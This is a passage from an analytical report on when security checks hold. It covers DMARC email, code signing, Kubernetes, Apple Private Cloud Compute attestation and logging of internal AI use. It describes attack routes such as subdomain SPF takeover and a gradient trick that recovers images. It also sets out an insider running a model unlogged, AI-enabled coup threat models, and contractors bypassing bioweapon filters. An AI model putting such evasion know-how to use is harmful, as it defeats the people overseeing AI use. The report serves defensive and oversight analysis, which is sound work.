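The largest providers do reject mail that fails under p=reject. Hamza, Jonker and colleagues (2026), in *Split Alignment*, sent test messages to 15 mail services from a domain with that policy. Eight services, including Gmail, Outlook.com and Yahoo, rejected forgeries that failed DMARC. The others put them in the spam folder or silently discarded them, although three had delivered some to the inbox until the researchers reported the fault. The test can't show whether the eight services broke the new standard, because they may have considered more than the policy,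 such as how rarely they had seen the domain before. Google says that the owner's policy "generally applies" but is one of several factors. This is compatible with RFC 9989, but it gives Ana's mailing list little assurance that a message with her unaltered From line would get through.

### Properly authenticated mail that fails

DNS faults can prevent even mail that travels directly from passing DMARC. Under RFC 9989, a message whose DNS lookup fails neither passes nor fails DMARC, and the receiver decides what to do with it. The receiver can return a temporary error, which is a useful alternative to failing open or failing closed.

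Mail specialists had noticed that receivers were refusing properly authenticated messages for no apparent reason. Hager and Petrlic, in *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, found such refusals in data from a large DMARC service and tried to reproduce the cause. Over four months they sent 109,649 identical messages, all with correct SPF, DKIM and DMARC settings, from six domains to accounts hosted by Microsoft and Google.

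The results depended on the length of the DKIM key and on which company answered DNS queries for the sending domain. These are the shares of messages with a temporary DKIM error:

| Length of DKIM key | DNS at Amazon's Route 53 | DNS at Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 bits | 8–9% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4,096 bits | 11–13% | 11–13% |

Only messages to Microsoft's accounts caused problems. The researchers attribute the pattern to the size of the DNS answers. A simple answer can hold up to 512 bytes, and a 2,048-bit public key takes up 410 of them. Cloudflare's answer fits, but Amazon's also lists the domain's DNS servers, which adds about 140 bytes and takes it over the limit. Larger answers need an extension called EDNS or a second query over a slower type of connection. A 4,096-bit key is too long for a simple answer from either company.

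Hager and Petrlic conclude that Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, handles EDNS badly. The pattern of errors supports this conclusion, but their direct evidence is weaker. They found a Microsoft DNS server that doesn't support EDNS, but other people's servers query it to find Microsoft's mail servers. Microsoft may use different software to look up a sender's key.

The percentages measure errors in the DKIM check, and the researchers did not report how many of these messages Microsoft refused. A message with such an error can still pass DMARC through SPF. But Outlook.com's rule for large senders requires both SPF and DKIM to pass, so a DKIM error could be enough for a refusal if the consumer service has the same fault. The test accounts were on Exchange Online, so the results don't show whether it does.

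SPF has a similar problem. Many online services ask a company to prove that it owns a domain by adding a text entry to its DNS records, and a receiver that looks up the SPF list has to fetch all of these entries too. Adobe's domain had 69 text entries, 67 of them for proving ownership. When Hager and Petrlic added artificial entries of this kind to one of their own domains, its temporary SPF errors doubled. In Palisade's scan, 2.6% of the domains with an SPF list had lookup failures, which can happen when the list refers to too many outside services or when one of those services changes.

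A company can remove old entries or use a shorter DKIM key, but a shorter key is less secure, and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency has recommended keys of more than 3,000 bits since 2025. A sender who follows this advice may therefore lose more mail than one who ignores it. The sender may not find out why, because the DMARC reports that Hager and Petrlic examined gave no reason for the refusals.

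### Forgeries through a forgotten subdomain

Other faults let forged mail pass. Hamza and colleagues checked 34.6 million subdomains of 3.2 million organisational domains, all with DMARC entries, and found 528,000 with a vulnerable SPF or DKIM entry. About 35,000 had an SPF list that authorised every IP address on the internet, and another 493,000 listed IP addresses that a stranger might be able to rent from a cloud company. Only 11 had a compromised DKIM key.

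A forgotten server shows how an attacker could use such a list.

1. A company sends mail from a rented cloud server and lists the server's address under old.shop.example.
2. It gives up the server but leaves the SPF list in place. The cloud company can now rent the address to somebody else.
3. An attacker obtains the address and sends a message with old.shop.example on the envelope and shop.example in the From line.
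4. SPF passes, because the address is on the list. By default a subdomain counts as a match, so DMARC passes too.

shop.example's policy makes no difference, since p=reject applies only to mail that fails DMARC. Gmail's requirement for both SPF and DKIM wouldn't stop the attacker either. Only one of the two has to match the From line, so he can add a valid DKIM signature from his own domain.

About 81,000 organisational domains had at least one vulnerable subdomain, and in 79,000 of these the weakness exposed the whole organisation's name. That is roughly 2.5% of the domains in the study. The researchers inferred this from public entries and did not try to rent the addresses, so an attacker could probably exploit fewer domains on a given day.

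The proposed remedy uses existing standards. The domain owner sets DMARC to require an exact domain match and signs all mail with DKIM for the domain in the From line. The owner also moves the working SPF list to a subdomain and gives the main domain an SPF list that authorises nobody. SPF still passes for the envelope sender, so spam filters don't penalise the mail, but only DKIM can produce a DMARC pass. All 15 services delivered legitimate test mail sent this way as reliably as ordinary authenticated mail.

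The proposed remedy may not meet future rules, because it deliberately leaves SPF not matching the From line. Section 8 of RFC 9989 requires full participants to send mail that matches the From line through both SPF and DKIM, and Google expects to require the same eventually. The IETF group discussed removing SPF from DMARC, which would have avoided the conflict, but could not agree.

### Deception that passes every check

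DMARC deals only with mail that uses somebody's exact domain without permission. A fraudster can register bank-help.example, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, and write to customers of bank.example. The message passes because he owns the domain in the From line. He can also put "Bank customer service" in the display name, which many mail programs show more prominently than the address. Herr and Levine state that DMARC addresses neither trick.

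The rules for bulk senders don't help much against fraudsters. One who writes to 40 accountants is far below the 5,000-message threshold, and one who sends more can meet the technical requirements as easily as an honest business. The limit on spam complaints may eventually stop a large campaign, but the fraudster can move to a new domain.

Taking over a real account is even more effective. An intruder with an employee's password can send mail through the company's own server, so SPF and DKIM pass and the message comes from an address the recipient already knows. The attackers who published malicious Red Hat packages obtained valid proof of origin in much the same way, through an employee's account.

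## What made refusal hold or fail in the four cases

An email from a stolen account, a malicious driver with Microsoft's signature and a password stealer with an Apple notarization ticket all get through because the proof they carry is genuine. Yet most Mac developers now submit their apps to Apple, and the largest mail providers reject forgeries of any domain whose owner asks them to. Each of the four systems has partly worked, and the table compares them on the six questions as of autumn 2026.

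| Question | Windows drivers | Apple notarization | Kubernetes | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the check be avoided? | Rarely, because Windows checks every kernel driver | Yes, with files that have no quarantine mark | Yes, by starting containers directly on a server | Yes, by writing to users of a lenient provider |
| Can the refused party switch it off? | Yes, with administrator rights and a restart | No, but an attacker can coach the user | Only with rights over the cluster or its policies | No |
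| What does the issuer examine? | The publisher, plus laboratory results or an automated scan | The developer, plus a scan for known malware | The builder's identity | Nothing; domain owners vouch for their own mail |
| Who pays for a wrong refusal? | Device owners and small publishers | Users and developers | The company that set the rule | Senders, recipients and mailing lists |
| What is exempt? | Older drivers on an allow list, and machines still in evaluation | Apps signed before June 2019 | By default, every namespace without a label | Domains with no reject policy, and smaller senders under the providers' own rules |
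| Does revocation reach the check? | Yes, but sometimes after years | Usually soon after Apple acts, if the Mac is online | Only if the owner writes a rule | Yes, once the owner corrects the DNS entry |

### Honest producers and determined attackers

Success can mean that honest producers comply or that determined attackers can't get a bad artifact accepted, and either can happen without the other. Publishers on Maven Central sign nearly everything, but few people seem to check the signatures, so signing probably stops few attackers. Hardly anyone signs images on Docker Hub, yet a company can configure its cluster to refuse every image its own workflow didn't build.

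The evidence on compliance is much better. Anyone can look up a DMARC entry, so researchers can count entries before and after a rule and compare the organizations it binds with everyone else. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of Chile's rules on cyber disclosure, puts DMARC adoption at US federal agencies at about 14% when the 2017 order came out and over 91% within eighteen months. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) collects counts for the million most popular domains, which no such order covered, and shows adoption rising from about 1% in 2015 to 5.1% in 2018. Certificate Transparency and Maven Central fit the same pattern.

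It's harder to tell how many attackers a check has stopped. Researchers can count the malicious drivers that Microsoft signed, but not the ones whose makers gave up. The indirect evidence shows that refusal makes attackers spend money or effort, but not that it stops them. Malware authors pay hundreds of dollars for a certificate, and Mac scammers moved to Terminal when the old override disappeared. Email is the exception, because researchers could send forgeries and count the ones that arrived. The strictest services kept every forgery of a p=reject domain out of the inbox. This is the best direct evidence in any of the four cases, but it covers only forgeries of an exact domain name.

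### Chokepoints and overrides

A chokepoint is neither necessary nor sufficient for refusal to work. Kubernetes has an almost complete one in the API server, but the cluster's owner can remove the check with one command. Email has no chokepoint, yet a few large providers still got many bulk senders to authenticate their mail.

These outcomes mostly depend on whether success means getting honest producers to comply or stopping attackers. To get honest producers to comply, the relying parties that refuse must serve a large part of the audience. An honest shop wants its newsletter to reach all its customers, so refusal by Gmail alone is reason enough to fix its settings. Stopping attackers requires refusal on every route, because a fraudster may need only one victim and can look for a less strict provider.

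Windows Vista's overrides for loading unsigned drivers were inconvenient enough that hardware makers signed their drivers anyway, but that inconvenience is much less of a deterrent to an intruder with administrator rights.

Wrong refusals sometimes weaken a rule. Google postponed its Certificate Transparency deadline, and Microsoft lengthened its evaluation period and made the driver policy easier to remove. In both cases the company's own users would have suffered. Yahoo kept its reject policy after it broke mailing lists, whose operators did most of the repair work. These cases suggest that refusal lasts longest when its mistakes harm people other than the company's own users, but the pattern isn't reliable. Apple kept checking certificates online after the 2020 outage, which hit its own customers.

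### Issuers that attackers can deceive

Microsoft and Apple each write the code that checks signatures and also grant the signatures, yet attackers have obtained signatures from both companies. So controlling both roles isn't enough to make refusal hold. It isn't necessary either, at least against forgery, because DMARC can stop forged email without a central issuer.

A sole issuer can trace a bad account's other submissions, but honest developers have no alternative if it rejects them. The number of issuers seems to matter less than what the proof has to establish. A computer can check whether a domain's key signed a message or whether an image carries a particular workflow's identity, but it can't reliably determine whether a program is harmless. Attackers therefore got malicious drivers and apps approved without stealing anything from the issuer. To defeat a check on origin, they generally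 had to take over an account or a build system, or find an entry that someone had left behind.

However, origin is useful only to a relying party that knows which origins to trust. The shop's cluster does, because it accepts only one named workflow. A mail provider has to accept mail from millions of domains it knows little about, and a fraudster can own one of them.

Exemptions did the least harm when they ended on their own, as they did when web certificates expired and people replaced their 32-bit computers. The exemption for old driver certificates stayed open for about ten years because it depended on a signing date, which attackers learned to falsify. Apple's revocation system looks faster than Microsoft's blocklist, but both companies often depended on outsiders to find the malware. There is no good measurement of how much harm the extra speed prevents.

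### Where the attacker stands

Comparisons between the four systems can mislead because the systems face attackers in very different positions. A mail forger can write whatever he likes in a message, but he has no control over the server that decides whether to accept it. This gives email an advantage that has little to do with the quality of DMARC.

The Mac attacker also starts as an outsider, but he can get the machine's owner to override the check, which the owner has the right to do. In Kubernetes, a web developer who can only start programs in one namespace is in much the same position as the mail forger, unlike the administrator who controls the policies.

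Of the four cases, refusal is hardest to enforce on Windows because the attacker often already has administrator rights. The check can withstand an administrator only if changing it requires something the administrator lacks. Microsoft's rule for custom drivers meets this condition because it requires a Secure Boot key. Switching off the whole policy no longer meets it, because Microsoft made that easier for legitimate owners, and Windows can't distinguish them from an attacker with administrator rights.

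So Windows could have a better check than email and still stop fewer of the people who try to get past it. The cases support a narrower conclusion that a check holds best against people who can't change it.

### Kraakman's conditions for enforcement by third parties

Long before any of these systems existed, Kraakman (1986) asked in *Gatekeepers* when the law should penalise people who didn't commit misconduct but could have prevented it by withholding their cooperation. He wrote mainly about professionals, such as accountants and lawyers, whose clients commit fraud. In the four systems, both the relying party and the issuer fit his description, since either can withhold something the attacker needs.

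Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
- The third parties have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

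The condition on penalties fits easily, because malware authors and mail forgers are hard to identify and often live in another country. The condition on incentives fits less well, because Microsoft, Apple and the large mail providers started refusing for their own reasons, without the threat of liability. This doesn't contradict Kraakman's theory, which is about when compulsion is justified, but it shows that private motives can achieve more than a reader might expect. These motives were weaker among small mail providers and cluster owners. The main legal order in these cases, issued to US agencies, bound domain owners but left receivers free to ignore DMARC.

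The cases most strongly support the demand for reliability regardless of alternatives. Making Microsoft the only signer removed the choice between certificate authorities, and attackers turned to new developer accounts and other companies' flawed drivers. An alternative can therefore be any other way to get the same result, not just a rival issuer.

Kraakman's condition on cost also holds up, since checking a signature takes far less work than judging a program's purpose. He distinguished "bouncers", who refuse people on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know their clients well enough to monitor them in detail. A mail server that applies DMARC is a bouncer. Microsoft and Apple do something closer to a chaperone's job, but they learn little about developers from an automated scan. Kraakman also counted harm to innocent third parties, which in DMARC's case were the mailing lists.

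Later writers found weaknesses in the theory. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) notes that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. This applies well to commercial CAs, which sold certificates to the publishers they vetted, but less well to Apple, for which a $99 fee is trivial. *Multiple Gatekeepers* argues that when several parties share the work, one party's power to deter fraud can depend on the others, and gaps can open between them. Email has this problem, because a list operator, a domain owner and a receiver can each follow their own rules and still lose a genuine message.

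Zittrain worried about the opposite case, in which one party is too effective. He expected regulators to turn to operating system makers, who could disable other people's software remotely, and argued against this because a short panic could lead to lasting restrictions. Governments didn't order the refusals described here, so the cases don't test his prediction. But the developers locked out of their Microsoft accounts in 2026 show how much one company's mistake can now affect.

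### The economics of adoption

Kraakman's theory assumes that somebody is already in a position to refuse. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, examine how a security measure becomes common enough for refusal to be practical. In their model, a user adopts when

benefit to the user, given who has already adopted > the user's cost

The benefit grows as others join. If the first adopters would lose money, nobody starts, even if everyone would gain from adopting together. In one version of the model, only the share of users who have adopted, x, matters:

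B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

Suppose, for illustration, that M, the benefit at full adoption, is 3 and the cost of adopting is 1. With these invented numbers, the benefit in the model exceeds the cost once about 9% of users have adopted.

Bob gains little from checking signatures if he still accepts unsigned email in Alice's name, but if he refuses all unsigned mail, he loses genuine messages from everyone who hasn't started signing. If this loss is 3 when nobody signs and falls linearly to zero when everyone does, adding it to the example raises the tipping point from 9% to 53%.

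Ozment and Schechter's remedy was for a domain to declare in a signed DNS entry that it always authenticates its messages. Bob could then refuse unsigned mail from that domain and still accept it from others, without the extra burden. A DMARC reject policy does almost exactly this, which helps explain how Gmail could act on such policies when few domains had one. The model doesn't account for mailing lists, though. Ana's provider signs all its mail, but her genuine message still reaches Ben through the list without valid proof.

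Their advice on partial mandates also fits. Credit card companies had made online merchants adopt HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, but in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 of the necessary certificates, compared with 40 million .com names. Similarly, US agencies complied with the order they were given, but most other domain owners carried on as before. Companies quickly took up SSH, a secure way to control a remote server, because they benefited without waiting for anybody else. A company that signs and checks its own container images also benefits on its own, but its example gives strangers on Docker Hub little reason to sign theirs.

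The simple version of the model treats all adopters alike, but Gmail's decision affected senders far more than the decisions of a thousand small providers could have. Ozment and Schechter also ruled out a global mandate for the internet because no government had the power to impose one, but Microsoft and Apple have since come close to imposing one on their own platforms by changing a default.

The other difficulty is that attackers also adopt the technology. When fraudsters notarize apps and authenticate their mail, a pass becomes weaker evidence that the relying party should trust the sender. In the model, by contrast, another adopter never makes the technology less valuable to existing users. Ozment and Schechter did see a related problem among issuers. Certificates had become so cheap, at as little as $20, that competing CAs cut costs by inspecting applicants less.

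### Conditions for refusal to hold

1. Refusal costs honest producers a large part of their audience. **Well supported** for compliance, by Certificate Transparency, Apple and the mail providers' rules.
2. The check covers every route by which an attacker could get the artifact used. **Well supported**, mostly by failures: attackers used unmarked files on Macs and flawed drivers that already had signatures.
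3. The opponent can't switch off the check or persuade someone else to do it. **Well supported** by the contrast between email and the other three systems, although they face different attacks.
4. The proof establishes something a computer can verify, such as origin, and the relying party knows which origins to trust. **Weakly supported**, because attackers also took over trusted origins and nobody has compared the rates of failure.
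5. Exemptions close without anyone having to act, and don't depend on a date the producer can falsify. **Weakly supported**, mainly by Windows and web certificates.
6. Wrong refusals are rare or cheap enough that the relying party doesn't abandon the rule. **Weakly supported**, since some companies retreated under pressure and others did not.
7. Revocation reaches the check before the artifact has done its damage. **Weakly supported**, because there are few comparable measurements and some malware needs to run only once.

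## 2024 to 2026: Devices that refuse AI servers running unlogged software

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) on 10 June 2024 to handle AI tasks that are too demanding for the model on a user's device. Since that year, iPhones, iPads and Macs have sent some AI requests to PCC servers, but they refuse to send them to any server that can't prove it is running publicly listed software. The relying party is the user's device, and the artifact it checks is the server's software.

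Apple built *Private Cloud Compute* (PCC) to protect privacy. A messaging service can encrypt messages so that its operator can't read them, but a model can't summarize an email without reading it, so the server has to decrypt the request. Apple promises that nobody else, including its own staff, can get at the data while the server has it. In an ordinary cloud service, users can't check such a promise, because the operator can change the software at any time without their noticing.

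### From the software release to the encrypted request

PCC servers provide proof through remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a distant machine is running. This is unrelated to attestation signing, Microsoft's quicker route for approving drivers. Suppose Lena asks her iPhone to summarize a long email.

1. Before this, Apple has published the measurements of its current server software in a transparency log. The measurements are hashes of all the code that runs on the server.
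2. When a server starts, it loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. Its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, prevents anyone from adding code later.
3. The server produces an attestation with its measurements and a public key. The matching private key can't leave the Secure Enclave.
4. Lena's phone asks for available servers and receives a small selection. The system that makes the selection doesn't know who is asking.
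5. The phone checks that each server has a valid certificate from Apple and compares its measurements with the log.
6. The phone encrypts the request with a key, and then encrypts that key separately for each server that passed.
7. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. One of the servers decrypts the email, returns a summary and deletes the data.

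The device refuses in step 6. A server that fails the check never gets the key, so it couldn't read the request even if somebody sent it a copy. A Mac's owner can override a refusal because the refused app is already on the Mac, but an unlisted PCC server has no request it can read.

### A server with an unlisted build

Suppose an Apple engineer wants to know why some summaries are slow. He writes a version of the server software that saves every prompt, gets it signed, and installs it on one server without adding it to the log. The extra code changes the software's hash, so when Lena's phone receives a list of four servers that includes this one, it finds no matching log entry for it and encrypts the key only for the other three. Lena gets her summary and notices nothing. If all four servers ran the unlogged version, the phone could not send the request.

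The engineer could get his build accepted by having Apple log it. Anyone could then see the entry, and Apple couldn't remove it without detection. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software update comes out first. Outsiders might therefore have to wait until 30 May to examine a build logged on 1 March, and the build could handle private requests in the meantime.

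Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, simulated a logged build that secretly keeps data. They set up two photo-processing servers, listed both in a log, and wrote a client that accepted only attested and logged software. The client accepted both servers, which returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. The client refused the second server after they removed its measurement from the log.

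While it was listed, the second server saved about 48 kilobytes for each photograph. It ran one step of AI training on a small copy of the picture and kept part of the gradient, the numbers that show how to adjust a model after each example. For a single picture and a simple first layer, the gradient follows this rule:

gradient for a pixel's weight = gradient for the bias × pixel value

If the two gradients are 0.1 and 0.2, the pixel's value was 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. The researchers divided this way for every pixel and recovered the 64 × 64 copy almost perfectly. The second server was at most about 2 milliseconds slower than the first, so a user would hardly have noticed.

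The trick needs a particular kind of network and one picture at a time. Husain and Nguyen ran it on their own computers, and they do not claim that Apple trains on users' photographs. But they are right that attestation identifies a program without showing what it does. Someone has to examine the published software to learn that, and a hidden training step could be hard to spot in a system built to run AI models.

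### Logged software and unlogged use

Apple adds an entry to PCC's log when it releases software. Nobody adds one when a person uses the model.

| Question | Can PCC's log answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which builds will devices accept? | Yes |
| Has Apple deleted or changed an earlier entry? | Yes |
| Who sent a particular request? | No |
| What did that person ask, and what did the model answer? | No |
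| How many requests did the servers handle last night? | No |

Apple deliberately made it hard to record how the servers are used. They have no general-purpose logging, and only predefined measurements can leave them. Administrators have no remote command line. Each server changes its storage encryption keys at every restart, which makes data stored before the restart unreadable.

The device has to show that it may use PCC, but it can do so without identifying its owner. Apple signs a token without seeing it, a method called a blind signature, so it can later recognise the token as genuine but can't tell which device received it. Apple can still limit how much anyone uses the service. In tests reported in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), one device credential allowed about 1,000 requests a day.

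Some newer features need to keep data briefly. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published documents, captured a recent table of contents from Apple's security guide. It lists a conversational agent that keeps limited data between requests, a modest exception to Apple's original promise to keep nothing after returning a response.

With PCC, users' devices also check only the servers they send requests to. Apple could run the same model for its own staff on another machine without involving a phone that could refuse to send requests. This matters if the concern is an insider.

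### Why devices can afford to refuse

Apple writes the software on both the device and the server, so it can log each release before any server runs it. Legitimate servers should therefore pass the device's check. Email has no such coordination between senders and receivers, which is why DMARC broke mailing lists.

Every request also has to pass the check, because a server can't read a request until the device has encrypted the request's key for that server. The device therefore controls which servers can read its owner's data. The owner has no reason to override the check, since an unlisted server wouldn't write a better summary. PCC had the check from its first day, so no older servers needed an exemption.

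An employee who maintains the servers has no more control over the device's check than a mail forger has over a DMARC check. Apple itself, however, could weaken the check in a software update, or issue a genuine certificate for a server that gives false attestations. An update would leave evidence on millions of devices, where researchers could examine it, but such a certificate might be harder to find.

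Apple says that several of its teams cross-check each server before issuing it a certificate, and that an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) is an audit report that covers these preparations from May 2025 to April 2026. In it, the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined management's assertions about its own controls. These measures probably protect users better against a dishonest employee than against a decision by Apple's management.

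### What independent researchers found at Apple

In October 2024 Apple released a detailed security guide and tools that let anyone run a slightly modified copy of the server software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also announced source code for some components, including the program on the user's device that enforces the check. Apple offers up to $1 million for an attack that takes full control of a server from outside, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

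Dittmar and colleagues carried out an independent study. They took apart the programs on iPhones and Macs and confirmed that these follow the protocol Apple describes, but they found several faults in how the servers handle tokens:

- A "one-time" token worked between two and five times.
- The servers accepted one-time tokens that came from a different device.
- They did not verify the signature on the longer-lived credential behind those tokens, although Apple's published code includes that step.
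- An extra value in each token could reveal which requests came from the same credential. Apple limits the risk by giving all the necessary parts only to the server that handles the request.

Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but it didn't change the protocol or the checks. The faults affect Apple's control over who uses PCC and, in the last case, users' anonymity, but none makes a device accept an unlogged server.

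The researchers also found that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from source and get identical files, so they can't confirm that the published code is the code on people's phones. They can examine the finished program instead, but that takes much more work.

### Google's and Meta's versions

Google and Meta have since built similar services. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists two uses on Pixel phones: more timely suggestions from a feature called Magic Cue, and summaries of recordings in more languages. In April 2025, Meta described Private Processing for WhatsApp, whose first uses included summarizing unread messages. According to AI CERTs, a training company, WhatsApp launched Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta's AI, on 13 May 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Incognito Chat also uses Private Processing.

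Meta's design is closer to Apple's. The WhatsApp app connects only if the server's measurements match a third-party log (Meta, 2025), which Cloudflare keeps. According to the *Public Report* (2025) by NCC Group, a security firm that Meta hired, the log also holds hashes of prompts. These are presumably Meta's standing instructions to the model rather than users' messages.

An outside log keeper makes it harder for a company to show researchers one version of its log and a particular user another. Apple keeps its own log and could try this, but it would be risky because Apple's tools let researchers check that the log is consistent. Meta would also need the cooperation of Cloudflare, which keeps its log. Meta still controls the keys that sign its software, as CyberInsider reported from NCC Group's review, so Cloudflare can make a bad build visible but doesn't vouch for the software.

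Google's client also refuses to send data to a server that fails verification, but it directly checks less of the system. Before sending anything, the client verifies the first server it reaches through an attested connection, according to The Hacker News (2025). That server then connects to the ones that run the model. Google explains in its technical brief that these servers verify one another against its internal reference values, and that a failed check blocks the connection. The user therefore depends on Google's reference values for the servers behind the first one.

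Google publishes hashes of some of its server software, and NCC Group (2025) reviewed the transparency log and the method for matching programs against it. But in its brief, Google still describes fuller verification by outsiders as future work.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the log? | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| Does the client itself refuse? | Yes, if the server's software isn't in the log | Yes, if the entrance server fails attestation; Google's servers check the rest | Yes, if the server's software isn't in the log |
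| Main hardware | Apple's own chips, and since 2026 also Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips | AMD processors and Google's AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA chips |

### When the hardware gives false evidence

All three services rely on hardware to report accurately what software is running. An attacker who extracts the key a processor uses to sign its reports can sign a false report that names approved software. The client then performs every check correctly but still accepts a server running unapproved software, much as Windows accepted Stuxnet's drivers because they were signed with stolen keys.

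Meta's servers use an AMD technology called SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the operator of the physical machine can't read it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) notes that researchers have publicly demonstrated attacks that extract keys from older versions of AMD's firmware. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the source code and found no way around Meta's limits on the use of messages, but cautioned that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technologies with "imperfect track records."

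Trail of Bits, a security firm that reviewed Meta's system, found that the WhatsApp client relied too much on what a server reported about itself, so compromised firmware could falsely report that it was up to date. Meta changed the client to read the firmware version from a certificate that AMD signs and to refuse any version below a minimum.

The attestation also contained no timestamp and no random value from the client, so the client could not tell whether the server had just made it. An attacker who had broken into a server could therefore keep presenting its old attestation after Meta had fixed the problem.

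Trail of Bits' full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), also found that the attestation wasn't tied to Meta's own machines. It could show that a genuine AMD processor was running the approved software, but that processor might have been in an attacker's building. Combined with the published attacks, this is a serious weakness, because people who own a machine can tamper with it at leisure. The report adds that outsiders couldn't reproduce Meta's server images, the same obstacle Dittmar and colleagues met at Apple.

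Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may break into some of its servers. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server. Each device encrypts its request for only a few servers, so an attacker who controls one server can read only a small share of all requests and can't choose whose.

### PCC in Google's data centres

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would no longer run only on Apple's own chips. It would also run in Google's data centres, for tasks that need Apple's largest models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Google's staff can maintain the machines but can't add a build to the approved list. Apple's own servers remain in use, according to InfoQ (2026).

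Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, which addresses the gap that Trail of Bits found at Meta. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one shouldn't be enough to fake it. But users now have to trust more companies' chips, firmware and supply chains, as Husain and Nguyen point out.

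Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026, so early requests to Google's data centres may have had weaker protection than the announcement describes. It promised to explain the new system in an updated security guide later in the year. Since September, Apple has also described a way to use PCC to certify that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw picture to PCC, and the servers check its signatures and produce the finished image.

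## Which of these conditions AI inference could meet

With Private Cloud Compute, a user's phone can refuse a server that runs unlisted software. But there is no phone to check the server when an AI company's employee runs a model on the company's servers. Suppose Paul maintains those servers and has administrator rights on them.

1. One night he takes a server out of the group that answers customers' requests.
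2. He copies the weights of the company's newest model onto it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.
3. He starts a free serving program, the software that loads the weights and answers requests, and leaves its logging off.
4. For four hours he asks the model how to break into a government network. Then he saves the answers on a memory stick and puts the server back.

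The company's record of model use has no entry for those four hours.

### Why unlogged use matters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would remove this obstacle for whoever controls them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites *AI-Enabled Coups* for the concern that insiders could misuse a company's strongest models without outside oversight.

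*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that one route to a coup has come closer. An attacker with strong hacking abilities could disable or take over enough autonomous weapons at once to decide a constitutional crisis. Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, can find and exploit software flaws by itself, but this route also requires armed forces to have deployed autonomous weapons widely.

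Employees often have such models before anyone else does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic heavily uses an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Delaney and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that its security standard did not cover "sophisticated insiders".

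Less sophisticated people have already misused internal access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that programs use to reach a model, and used it for work nobody had assigned them. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological-weapons requests. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists another case, involving "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources," from the company's August 2026 report. Paul would be harder to notice than the contractors because he needs no key and sends nothing through the company's ordinary service.

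Laws in California and New York require AI developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators whether they log every interaction with internal models, and Charnock and colleagues also list logging among the things to disclose. Regulators could learn from such a report that a company keeps no log, but the report wouldn't prevent any server from running without one.

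### Four places to refuse

A machine or a person could refuse something at four points between the stored weights and the use of an answer.

| Point | Artifact | Relying party | Who can switch the check off? | Does anyone now refuse unsigned items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the weights | The model's files | The program that loads them | The server's administrator | Perhaps some companies; common tools leave the check to the user |
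| Starting the serving software | A container image | The cluster's API server | The cluster's administrators | Yes, in some clusters |
| Accepting a request | A prompt to a model, or an AI agent's request to a website | The serving software, or the website | The server's administrator, or the website's owner | AI services refuse prompts without a valid key; websites have no general rule against unsigned requests |
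| Accepting an output | A text, picture or video | The reader or platform | The same reader or platform | Apparently no large platform |

### Signed models

For the first point, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing, which lets publishers sign a model's files much as they sign other software. OpenSSF says the method works with models of any size and format, and that publishers can sign with Sigstore identities, self-signed certificates or ordinary key pairs. Contributors came from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and IBM, among others (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025.

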